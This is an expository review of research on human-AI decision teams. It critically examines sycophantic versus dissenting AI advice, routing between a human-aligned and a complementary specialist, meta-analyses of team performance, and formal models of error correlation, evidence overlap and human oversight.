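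In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of an AI. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.78 points lower for respect than the version without special instructions, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the version without special instructions, although the evidence that the four versions differed overall on this measure was borderline. People changed their opinions at similar rates with all four versions.

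These questions have no correct answers, so the study measured only attitudes. In a second study, 198 people each revised two emails with feedback from one of the versions, and an AI grader scored the results. The final emails were about equally good in all four groups. More honest feedback therefore lowered approval of the AI somewhat in the discussions and did not measurably improve the emails. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked the tone of the disagreement more than the disagreement itself.

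*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment on a task with a correct answer, in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of an AI. It compared feedback that supported their current guess, feedback that could prove the guess wrong, and an ordinary chatbot. The researchers expected the challenging feedback to lead to more discoveries and less unwarranted confidence. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the paper as evidence that using AI may heighten confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as supporting what one already believes.

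None of these experiments tested a dissenting adviser on a series of cases like the clinician's, where each case has a correct diagnosis. Developers could test a milder design on such cases, based on Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot, which was friendly and mostly took the user's side but also raised points against their view. People made better decisions with it than they did alone. For a clinician who is sure a spot is a mole, this might be a screen that accepts her diagnosis but points out the one feature that fits melanoma better.

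## Whether the experiments show that routing resolves the conflict

Amin and colleagues tested routing in two computer experiments, one on invented college applicants and one on the WoofNette photographs. In both, routing between an agreeing specialist and a complementing one gave the best results. But no live person used the router. The researchers simulated people's answers and, for the photographs, used their own reliance formula to calculate how often people would take the advice. The experiments can show how well routing works if the formula is right, but they can't test the formula.

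### Two groups of college applicants

The first experiment is a simpler version of the college admissions simulation by Mahmood and colleagues. Grades and test scores are drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the privileged and underprivileged groups are normally equal in size. The correct decision follows a different rule in each group:

- Admit a privileged applicant if (0.5 + δ) × score + (0.5 − δ) × grades ≥ 0.5.
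- Admit an underprivileged applicant if (0.5 + δ) × grades + (0.5 − δ) × score ≥ 0.5.

The number δ controls how far apart the rules are. At its usual value of 0.25, the test score counts three times as much as grades for privileged applicants and a third as much for the others. An applicant with a test score of 0.8 and grades of 0.3 gets 0.675 under the rule for privileged applicants and 0.425 under the other rule, so the college should admit her only if she is privileged.

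The simulated decision makers are confident about privileged applicants and unsure about underprivileged applicants. In the standard set-up, they are always right when confident. The researchers trained an aligned specialist on people's decisions about privileged applicants and a complementary specialist on the correct decisions about underprivileged ones. They also trained a single model on all applicants. All three models were logistic regressions, and the router knew which group each applicant belonged to.

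Amin and colleagues then changed four features of the simulation and measured how much more accurate routing was than the single model.

| What they varied | Range | Effect on routing's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two rules (δ) | 0 to 0.5 | Grew as the rules moved apart |
| People's accuracy on privileged applicants | 50% to 100% | Grew with accuracy |
| Share of applicants who are privileged | Small to large | Largest when the groups were about equal |
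| How reliably the router knows the group | Guessing to certainty | Grew in a straight line |

All four results match the direction that the theorem on routing's gain predicts. In a further test, the researchers raised the share of privileged applicants from 50% to 99%, which moved the single model closer to the aligned specialist. Each further gain in agreement then brought a larger loss of accuracy on underprivileged applicants, and this loss grew faster when people were less reliable on privileged applicants.

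The sizes of the gains are harder to interpret. In the version Amin and colleagues published, the plot for people's accuracy has a scale of about four points in either direction, while the scale for the router's knowledge runs to 15. Both plots should end at the same standard set-up, where people are always right and the router is certain of the group. The paper doesn't explain why the scales differ so much.

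### What the router knows and the single model doesn't

The paper lists only the grade average and the test score as inputs for the models. The router also has access to the group, and this extra information alone can account for its advantage.

The two rules give different answers for a fraction δ / (0.5 + δ) of applicants, which is one third at the usual setting. If the groups are equal in size, a model that isn't given the group will get half of these applicants wrong whatever it answers. Its accuracy across all applicants therefore can't exceed 83.3%, however flexible it is and however long it trains. Two perfect specialists with a router that is given the group would be right on every applicant.

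The resulting advantage of 16.7 points comes entirely from knowing the group. When δ is 0.5, the same calculation gives 25 points, which fits the scale of the researchers' plot. The single logistic regression isn't a poor model here, because with equal groups the best straight boundary gives grades and scores the same weight and reaches 83.3%, the most any model with those two inputs could achieve.

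A developer could also give a single model the group as an input. A decision tree could check the group, then apply the rule for that group. A logistic regression would need extra inputs that let the weights on grades and scores differ between groups, because adding the group alone would only shift the cut-off. Either model could then give the same answers as the routed pair.

If the router identifies the group correctly with probability q, perfect specialists have an advantage of q/3 − 1/6 over the single model. At 80% reliability this is 10 points, so Amin and colleagues are right that a moderately reliable router keeps much of the gain, but at 50% the advantage is zero.

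### The researchers' own checks

To check whether the result depended on logistic regression, Amin and colleagues repeated the test with decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees), a small neural network and a support vector machine that can fit curved boundaries. Routing kept its advantage in every case, and the advantage grew as the specialists' predictions diverged.

This rules out the explanation that routing does better only because a single straight line can't follow two rules. But if the other models also saw only grades and scores, none of them could have been right on more than 83.3% of applicants in the usual set-up. If routing's advantage came from the missing information, we would expect it to remain after the switch to more flexible models.

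The researchers also checked whether they had given the single model a bad objective. They trained five versions that put a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 on the confident group, and routing beat all of them on accuracy and training loss. The most accurate single models were sometimes those with a weight of 0 or 1. A boundary halfway between the two groups' rules can be wrong for both groups, so a boundary that gets one group entirely right can be more accurate overall. If 75% of applicants are privileged, for example, a perfect aligned specialist would get all of them right and two thirds of the others, or 91.7% overall. That is again the limit for a model that doesn't know the group, so no choice of weight could have closed the gap.

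The admissions experiment does not include a behaviour-aware AI, the strongest single-model alternative to routing. It also has little conflict between agreeing with people and being right. In the standard set-up, people make no mistakes on privileged applicants, so an AI that agrees with them there is also correct. When the researchers lowered people's accuracy, they made the mistakes random, so the aligned specialist had no consistent error to copy. The simulation mostly tests whether two groups with different rules need different models.

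### Simulated teams on WoofNette

The second experiment is closer to a real task. It uses the ten WoofNette classes, five of everyday objects and five of dogs. Amin and colleagues based their simulated people on the earlier pilot, in which workers without AI gave 4,644 answers about 500 images from these classes.

As before, the researchers used agreement among the workers as a proxy for self-confidence. They also counted how often workers gave each answer to each class of image, and drew the simulated answers from those frequencies. A simulated person therefore mistakes border terriers for Australian terriers about as often as the workers did.

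For each decision, the researchers drew a confidence threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 and then applied the reliance formula.

Every adviser used a ResNet-50 image network already trained on ImageNet, the collection the photographs come from. The researchers stopped training early, when a network was about as accurate as people, to leave room for people to contribute. The last column of the table compares the team with whichever was more accurate alone, the person or the AI.

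| Adviser | AI alone | Team | Team compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (person alone) | | 65.10% | |
| Standard AI | 69.87% | 69.13% | −0.7 points |
| Aligned AI | 61.71% | 60.73% | −4.4 points |
| Complementary AI | 61.01% | 69.96% | +4.9 points |
| Behaviour-aware AI | 64.99% | 70.90% | +5.8 points |
| Ideal routing | 80.37% | 74.75% | −5.6 points |
| Routing by the specialists' confidence | 82.64% | 75.13% | −7.5 points |

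Amin and colleagues report that routing gives a relative gain in team accuracy of up to 9% over the standard AI and 6% over the behaviour-aware AI. Team accuracy was 75.13% with routing, compared with 69.13% with the standard AI and 70.90% with the behaviour-aware AI, differences of 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points. The paper's margins of error are all below one point, so chance is unlikely to explain either difference.

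The simulated people did worse with the aligned AI than alone. They trusted it because it agreed with them when they were confident, and then followed it on images where its answers were worse than their own.

The routed teams had the highest team accuracy, at 75.13%, but did not achieve complementary team performance, because the routed AI alone was right on 82.64% of images, 7.5 points more. Teams with the complementary and behaviour-aware AIs did achieve it, because both AIs were weaker than people overall but strong where people were unsure. For a developer who must leave the final decision to a person, 75.13% is still better than 70.90%. Someone who could let the AI decide would get higher accuracy that way, so for them the case for routing depends entirely on the reasons for keeping a person in charge.

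### Why the routed pair was so accurate

Amin and colleagues stress that routing worked even though each specialist on its own was less accurate than the standard AI. But the pair was nearly 13 points more accurate than the standard AI. People should make better decisions with a much more accurate adviser, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement was due to trust.

The early stopping probably favoured the pair. The figures in the table imply that the specialists were right on about 80% of images in their own regions and 42% in each other's. A specialist with overall accuracy near 65% can already be very good at its own half of the task, because its failures on the other half lower the average. Routing then keeps those failures out of the pair's score. A single network trained on both halves reaches the same limit while it is still mediocre at each. The limit was meant to hold the AI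 to about human accuracy, but the routed pair ended up 17.5 points above it.

A fairer comparison would train the single network until it was as accurate as the pair. The paper doesn't include one, but a rough calculation suggests the result. In the tables from Mahmood and colleagues, the pilot workers were right on 86% of the objects and 46% of the dogs. Suppose people are confident about all the objects and unsure about all the dogs, and half the images show each. Take a single network that is right on 90% of objects and 75% of dogs, for an overall accuracy of 82.5%. If its mistakes are unrelated to people's, both will be right on about 77% of the objects, so people will follow its advice on the dogs about 77% of the time. The reliance formula then gives a team accuracy of

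66% + 0.5 × 0.77 × (75% − 46%) ≈ 77%

This is slightly above the routed pair's 75%. The estimate is crude, since some dogs are easy to recognise and some objects aren't, but it suggests that an ordinary network of equal accuracy might have done as well without a router.

Such a network would be easy to build because fully trained networks are extremely accurate on these photographs, as Mahmood and colleagues note. Under the same assumptions, a perfect AI would give a team accuracy of about 89%. Early stopping is a reasonable way to imitate tasks that AI can't master, such as a diagnosis that depends on information missing from the image. The imitation is imperfect, though, because a specialist would also do poorly on its own half of a hard task.

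The number of networks also matters, because the routed pair has two separately trained ResNet-50 networks and each model it is compared with has only one. A useful control would be two networks trained on the true answers, one concentrating on easy images and the other on hard ones, with the same router choosing between them. If that pair did equally well, the first network in the original pair would not need to learn what people say.

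On WoofNette, routing by confidence avoids the main problem of the admissions experiment because it uses only the image, so it has no information that a single network lacks. It also matched ideal routing, with team accuracies of 75.13% and 74.75%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because the theorem that guarantees it requires very strict conditions.

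The confidence-based router's own accuracy was 2.3 points higher than that of ideal routing, which is too much to attribute to chance. The router must sometimes have picked the specialist that happened to be right even when it didn't match the person's region. It may therefore have worked mainly as an ordinary way of combining two networks, with the more confident one answering. The paper doesn't report how often the router's choice matched the person's region, which would help to show whether this is what happened.

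WoofNette is also a favourable test for a router that receives only the image, because most of what makes an image hard for people, such as showing a terrier rather than a golf ball, can be detected from the image. A clinician's confidence can also depend on things the image doesn't show.

### How the reliance formula compares with live behaviour

The team accuracies in the table all depend on the formula that links disagreement to reliance. Mahmood and colleagues' live experiment on the same images provides a rough check of that formula. The AI trained mainly on images that people find hard was right on 63% of the objects, compared with 86% for the standard AI, so the formula implies that people should have trusted it much less.

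The next table compares the experiment's results with two predictions. Both use the accuracies of the experiment's two AIs and of the pilot workers, and both treat objects as the confident region and dogs as the unsure one. The first prediction assumes that people always take advice on dogs. The second lowers their reliance using Amin and colleagues' formula.

| | Team with standard AI | Team with AI trained on hard images | Difference |
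|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted if disagreement has no effect | 73.5% | 78.5% | 5.0 points |
| Predicted by the reliance formula | 71.5% | 72.8% | 1.2 points |
| Observed with live participants | 68% | 75% | 7 points |

Neither prediction gets the levels right, but the simpler one comes much closer to the difference between the two AIs. The reliance formula predicts that people's loss of trust in the AI should have erased most of the benefit of complementary training. In the simulated teams, the complementary AI was also less than one point ahead of the standard AI, but live participants gained seven points. Chance could explain part of the gap between the simulated and live results, but probably not most of it.

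Real people with a complementary AI therefore scored about as well as simulated people with a router. The two figures come from different networks and different sets of test images, so they don't prove that routing adds nothing. Each participant also saw only 18 images, which may have been too few for them to lose trust. Lu and Yin found that disagreement reduced reliance after 20 confident cases without feedback, but by at most about half as much as the formula assumes. Over hundreds of cases, the effect might grow as people notice the pattern, or shrink as they learn which kinds of advice to ignore.

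### A trial that could settle the question

No replication or follow-up with live participants appears to have come out since Amin and colleagues published their paper in March 2026. A trial that separated the effects of trust, accuracy and information could settle most of the questions the simulations leave open.

Fully trained networks should still make many mistakes on the task, so that the researchers don't have to stop training early. Diagnosing skin conditions from photographs would be suitable if the networks were no better at it than the participants. For each case, participants would give an answer and a confidence rating, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. They would learn the true diagnosis only occasionally, as many clinicians do, because regular feedback can reverse the effect of disagreement on trust.

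The researchers would assign participants at random to one of five advisers:

| Adviser | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Complementary specialist on every case | Whether contradicting confident people lowers reliance elsewhere |
| Behaviour-aware single model | Whether one model can match the pair |
| Routed pair, without an explanation of the routing | Whether routing improves decisions |
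| Routed pair, with an explanation of the routing | Whether the benefit survives disclosure |
| Routed pair in which both specialists learn the true answers | Whether the first specialist needs to agree with people |

The single model should have as many adjustable parameters as the two specialists together, the same training data and the same amount of training. It should also have all the information the router has, including the participant's confidence rating if the router uses it. Otherwise routing could again do better just because the router had more information.

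The main measure of reliance would be how often people switch to the AI's answer when it differs from theirs on a case where they are unsure. To compare reliance fairly, the researchers could reserve some of these cases and give everyone the complementary specialist's advice on them. Any difference in switching between the first group and the routed groups would then come from what people had seen on other cases. The researchers should repeat the measurement over several sessions to see whether trust declines, recovers or stays the same.

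If people with the complementary specialist kept following its advice in the later sessions, routing would have no loss of trust to repair. If their reliance fell and the routed group's didn't, that would be good evidence for the central claim of Amin and colleagues. The explained version would test the honesty objection to routing by showing whether that trust depends on people not knowing how the adviser works. Researchers should also record how confident people are in their wrong final answers, since a router could raise team accuracy while making the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

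The trial would need about 1,700 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4.2-point gap between routing and the behaviour-aware AI, if all decisions were independent. Decisions by the same person aren't independent, so a safer design would have 100 people in each group make 200 decisions each. If disagreement affects real people half as strongly as the formula assumes, the gap could be about half as large, and detecting it would take roughly four times as many decisions.

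## When a person with AI advice beats both the person and the AI alone

In the WoofNette simulation, the routed pair was more accurate on its own than with a person making the final decision. Experiments with live participants often have the same result, so it is important to know when advice can be expected to produce complementary team performance, where the person and AI together do better than either alone, and when the AI would do better by itself.

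### What people and AI achieve together on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well the person did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores.

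Across 370 results, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The second difference varied with the task and with whether the person or the AI was better alone.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 |
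| Creation tasks (producing text, images and so on) | +0.19, which could be due to chance |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |

About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, such as diagnosis. Whether the person or the AI was better alone made the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, higher than either alone.

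The clinical results described earlier fit this pattern. The endoscopists were more accurate than their AI tool when working alone, and with its advice they still outperformed it. The dermatology clinicians and the radiologists were less accurate than their AI tools, and did not outperform them even with advice.

Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. If advice improves a person's accuracy by 10 points, the team will beat an AI that is 5 points better than the person, but not one that is 20 points better. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that weaker decision makers use advice badly.

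Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyses the same studies and suggests a reason. Explanations were associated with gains over the better of the person or the AI alone when participants also learned the outcomes, and with losses when they didn't. Feedback may help people learn which explanations to believe, but studies with and without feedback also differ in other ways.

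A later synthesis covers generative AI, which was rare in the earlier experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find studies, read them and extract results from the 420 papers the agents included. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The uncertainty ranges of the two syntheses overlap, so the lower figure doesn't show that teams have become worse, but newer AI evidently hasn't solved the problem.

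Gains were larger when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Crowdworkers benefited less than other participants, and many experiments on trust and complementary training recruited them. These comparisons are exploratory, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Both syntheses also depend on which tasks researchers chose to study, and those tasks may not resemble how a hospital would use AI.

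### Similar skill and different errors

For a team to beat both its members, each must be able to correct some of the other's mistakes. According to Hemmer and colleagues, this potential can come from differences in the information the person and the AI have or in their abilities.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a mathematical condition. They tested whether a person paired with a machine beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines, whereas complementary team performance only requires beating one person and one machine. A statistical model merged each pair's answers and confidence, so nobody had to decide whether to take advice.

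Each member of a pair has a skill level a, which measures how far their internal score for the right answer tends to exceed their scores for wrong ones, relative to the noise. The correlation ρ measures how much the noise in the two members' scores moves together. The pair's accuracy rises with r, where

r² = (a₁² + a₂² − 2ρ·a₁·a₂) / (1 − ρ²)

For two equally skilled members, this simplifies to 2a² / (1 + ρ), so a pair does better when its members' errors are less correlated. The mixed pair is best if its r is higher than both the r of two people and the r of two machines.

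The researchers tested the condition on 4,800 noisy photographs. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Pairing a person with a machine usually worked well, but pairing a person with AlexNet, an older and weaker network, sometimes helped less than pairing them with a second person.

A large gap in skill can cancel the benefit of making different errors. Suppose a person answers 76% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the correlations are 0.33 for a person and a machine and 0.71 for two machines, values that Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions. By the formula, the person and machine beat two machines only if each machine is less than about 84% accurate. Above that, a second machine helps more than the person, even though its errors are more like the first one's.

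### When the AI repeats what the person already knows

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, study a person who combines her own opinion with the AI's and may do it badly. Their model covers yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely beforehand.

The person and the AI each have a set of cues, such as the colour or the border of a skin spot. In the basic model, all cues are equally informative, and capability τ is the number of cues multiplied by how informative each one is. A person or AI with capability τ is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

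Evidence overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI bases its answer on ten features of a spot and the clinician has noticed eight of them, the overlap is 0.8, and only two features are new to her.

The person weighs her own evidence by w_H and the AI's by w_A, adds them up, and answers yes if the total favours yes. Two traits determine the weights. Awareness, α, runs from 0 for someone who ignores the overlap to 1 for someone who allows for it fully. Trust, β, is 1 for someone who takes the AI's evidence at face value and lower for someone who discounts it. With τ_H for the person's capability and τ_A for the AI's, the weights are

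w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

w_A = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

and the formula for accuracy is

team accuracy = Φ( (w_H·τ_H + w_A·τ_A) / √(2(w_H²·τ_H + w_A²·τ_A + 2·w_H·w_A·λ·τ_A)) )

The last term under the square root is the penalty for counting shared evidence twice. A fully rational person, with α and β both equal to 1, avoids this mistake and never does worse with the AI than the better of the two would alone. Her accuracy matches Steyvers and colleagues' formula for yes-or-no questions, with ρ = λ√(τ_A/τ_H). In this model, any loss from working together therefore comes from how the person uses the advice.

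Someone who ignores the overlap gives her own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of β. For her, Kong and colleagues derive three regions:

- **The person alone is best** if the overlap is above 1 − β/2 and the AI's capability is below τ_H(β + 2λ − 2)/β.
- **The AI alone is best** if its capability is above τ_H × [2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ).
- **The team is best** between these limits. If the overlap is 1 − β/2 or less, there is no lower limit, and even a weak AI helps.

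### A worked example of overlap

Suppose a clinician has a capability of 1, trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap. Alone, she is right 76.0% of the time. The table shows her accuracy with several AIs.

| AI's capability | AI alone | Team, overlap 0.2 | Team, overlap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 76.7% | 75.6% |
| 0.2 | 62.4% | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| 0.6 | 70.8% | 79.8% | 76.0% |
| 1.0 | 76.0% | 81.9% | 77.2% |
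| 1.2 | 78.1% | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| 4.0 | 92.1% | 91.6% | not possible |

For example, with a capability of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.8, the formula gives Φ(1.2/√3.04), or 75.4%. The AI makes her slightly worse because she has already taken into account most of the information in its advice. With an overlap of 0.2, an equally accurate AI raises her score to 77.3%.

At the higher overlap, improving the AI from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the team's accuracy from 75.6% to 75.4%. The better AI speaks more strongly, but most of its additional evidence is also hers. The team recovers as the AI improves further and breaks even with the clinician alone at a capability of 0.6. (The last cell has no value because 80% of that AI's evidence would be more than all the evidence she has.)

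Overlap also determines how accurate the AI can become before it outperforms the team. At an overlap of 0.8, the team is best only while the AI's own accuracy is between 70.8% and 77.7%. At an overlap of 0.2, the upper limit is 89.9%.

Distrusting the AI can make up for ignoring the overlap. With the AI of capability 0.2 and an overlap of 0.8, a rational clinician would give the AI's evidence a weight of 0.23 and score 76.1%. A clinician who ignores the overlap but discounts all AI evidence to a quarter also scores 76.1%. The same distrust hurts the team when the AI's evidence adds more information. At an overlap of 0.2, it means the AI alone overtakes the team at an accuracy of 80.9% instead of 89.9%.

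A weak AI does little harm in this example. A clinician who trusted it fully would lose at most 1.3 points, even if she already had all of its evidence. Failing to benefit from a strong AI can do much more harm.

### Estimates from people answering exam questions

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Their estimates use 2,199 answers from 315 of these workers. The workers first answered alone and rated their confidence. They then received a definite recommendation from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again.

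AI advice raised workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers advised by GPT-4o scored 85.1%, below the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. Those advised by Llama scored 79.5%, which was not significantly different from the 78.7% Llama scored alone.

The estimate of trust was 0.285, meaning that workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the rational weight. Yet they followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. These two figures are compatible because of how the researchers measured the AI's evidence. They had each AI answer every question up to 50 times and treated its success rate as the strength of its evidence, so an AI that was right every time had extremely strong evidence. The workers saw a single conversation and couldn't know this rate, so some of what looks like distrust may be reasonable uncertainty about how reliable the answer was.

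The researchers simulated a rule for disagreements to see how much workers might gain from better-calibrated trust in the AI. The rule picked the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's success rate on the question. With GPT-4o, it chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by about 2.6 points, to 87.7%. With Llama, it did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because the workers could read Llama's reasoning, which the rule didn't take into account. Telling people to trust AI more would therefore help with some systems and hurt with others.

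The data are much less informative about overlap. Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates are low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. By task, they are about 0.20 for maths and close to zero for moral reasoning. A different method gave 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, which reverses their order. The estimate of awareness was 0.32 by one method and 1 by the other. The researchers can therefore reject the idea that workers ignored overlap completely, but can't say how far workers allowed for it. They also assigned each AI to a region by comparing measured accuracies, so the results illustrate the regions but don't test the formulas for the regions' limits.

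### What a stronger AI means for each approach

The ChatBench counts show why a better AI is harder to improve on. Workers ended with the right answer 51 times after a wrong recommendation from GPT-4o, but they ended with a wrong answer 89 times after a right one. With Llama, the counts were 74 and 66. Workers handled both AIs' advice about equally well, but GPT-4o made fewer mistakes for them to catch. They avoided 38% of GPT-4o's mistakes and 33% of Llama's, and lost 8% or 9% of the right answers.

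Suppose a person is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and she always keeps her answer when the AI agrees with it. The result from Campagner and colleagues implies that she then beats the AI only if she rejects more wrong answers from it than right ones.

| AI's accuracy | Cases where only she is right | Cases where only the AI is right | How many times likelier she must be to reject wrong advice than right advice |
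|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 14% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 1 |
| 90% | 8% | 18% | 2.25 |
| 95% | 4% | 19% | 4.75 |
| 99% | 0.8% | 19.8% | about 25 |

With a 70% accurate AI, a person can reject right advice somewhat more readily than wrong advice and still come out ahead. With a 99% accurate AI, she has to tell right advice from wrong almost perfectly, which she is unlikely to do unless she has information the AI lacks.

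Supporters of complementary training can cite Kong and colleagues' model. In it, if the person ignores overlap and the AI's capability stays the same, less overlap always makes the team more accurate. It also widens the range in which the team beats both the person and the AI alone. But overlap in the model refers to shared evidence, while the training methods described earlier change which cases the AI gets right, so an AI trained on the spots that clinicians find hard may still use the same features they do. Shifting the AI's errors to cases people find easy will also help less as AI improves. Giving people evidence they lack, as ComplLLM does, may remain useful for longer.

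In the model, an AI that copies the clinician doesn't make her more accurate. A perfect copy has an overlap of 1 and the same capability as she does, so her accuracy stays at 76.0%, although she becomes surer of her answers if she counts its evidence as new. A copy that has learned only half of her evidence lowers her accuracy to 74.9%. However, the model treats trust as fixed, so it leaves out the benefit that Amin and colleagues expect from agreement. These results also don't count against human-aligned confidence, because the AI's confidence in the model is human-aligned from the start. Stronger evidence for yes from either the clinician or the AI always makes yes more likely.

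Routing can recover only part of the accuracy lost when a person has the final say over a strong AI's advice. In the worked example for routing, the team scored 92.75% with a perfect AI and 95% with one that repeated the clinician's confident mistakes. The perfect AI would score 100% if it made the decisions itself, so leaving them to the clinician loses 7.25 points, and switching to the AI that repeats her confident mistakes recovers only 2.25 of them.

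*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026) simulates nursing decisions and finds that when clinicians seldom defer to the AI and are right at most 70% of the time on their own, no AI is accurate enough to bring the team's error rate below 10%.

Kong and colleagues recommend withholding a weak AI's advice, showing advice when the team does best, and letting a strong AI decide. Methods that adapt when and how the AI gives advice fit these recommendations best. A developer could also apply different rules within one task, letting the AI make the decision in the kinds of case where it clearly does better alone, as in a deferral system, and having it advise on the rest. There is still little evidence on dividing work this way. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate sub-tasks to people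 and AI in advance. The average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to rule out a loss.

### Letting the AI decide

If the AI alone is more accurate than the team, a person who always followed its advice would do as well as the AI. Leaving ethical and legal considerations aside, Steyvers and Kumar ask why anyone should then involve a person. In ChatBench, handing the decision to GPT-4o would have raised accuracy by 3.3 points, more than the simulated rule did.

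In medicine, those ethical and legal considerations are often the main reason to keep a person involved. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists several concerns that accuracy doesn't measure. Someone may have to justify a decision, which requires a record of what the person and the AI each contributed. People may also lose skills if they rely on the AI too much, or end up approving its decisions without any real influence over them.

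Average accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. A missed melanoma is usually worse than a needless biopsy, so a team could be less accurate than the AI and still do less harm. And a test on past cases can't guarantee that the AI will do equally well with a new scanner or a different group of patients. A clinician might notice that something is wrong in those situations.

These are good reasons for oversight, but they don't show that a particular overseer provides it. A clinician who accepts every recommendation takes the blame for the AI's mistakes without preventing any. A hospital that keeps her in charge should measure how many of the AI's mistakes she catches and how many of its right answers she overrules, then decide whether catching those mistakes justifies losing those right answers. The ChatBench workers with GPT-4o avoided 51 mistakes but lost 89 right answers.

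Showing a clinician an AI that agrees with her also makes oversight harder. If she and the AI are meant to check each other, their disagreements need to be visible. The aligned specialist hides some of them when she is confident, which is when she is least likely to look for a mistake herself.

### Whether complementary team performance is the right test

Ferrario and colleagues make further criticisms of complementary team performance. A team can beat both the person and the AI on the whole dataset but do worse than one of them for one group of patients. Beating both also doesn't show whether the gain will last after the AI is updated or people change how they work. If the AI never makes a mistake, no team can beat it, even though a person who always follows its advice would make perfect decisions.

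They propose treating past complementarity as evidence of how reliable a way of working is, rather than as the goal. They ask when a patient, manager or regulator is justified in accepting a decision that a person made with an AI. They answer with computational reliabilism, the philosophical theory that people are justified in accepting a result if the process behind it usually gives good ones. If a person with AI advice has beaten both the person and the AI alone in the past, that is a sign of a reliable process, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Other signs include tests at outside institutions, separate results for different patient groups, trained users, and monitoring after updates.

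Checking whether a team beats both the person and the AI alone is more useful for finding problems in how people use AI advice than for choosing between versions of the AI, especially as AI improves. Suppose clinicians score 70% alone, their AI scores 78%, and together they score 80%, so the team passes the test. An update then raises the AI to 90% and the team to 86%. The team now fails because the clinicians overrule the AI too often, which the hospital should know. But the failure is no reason to go back to the old version, since patients get more correct diagnoses with the new one.
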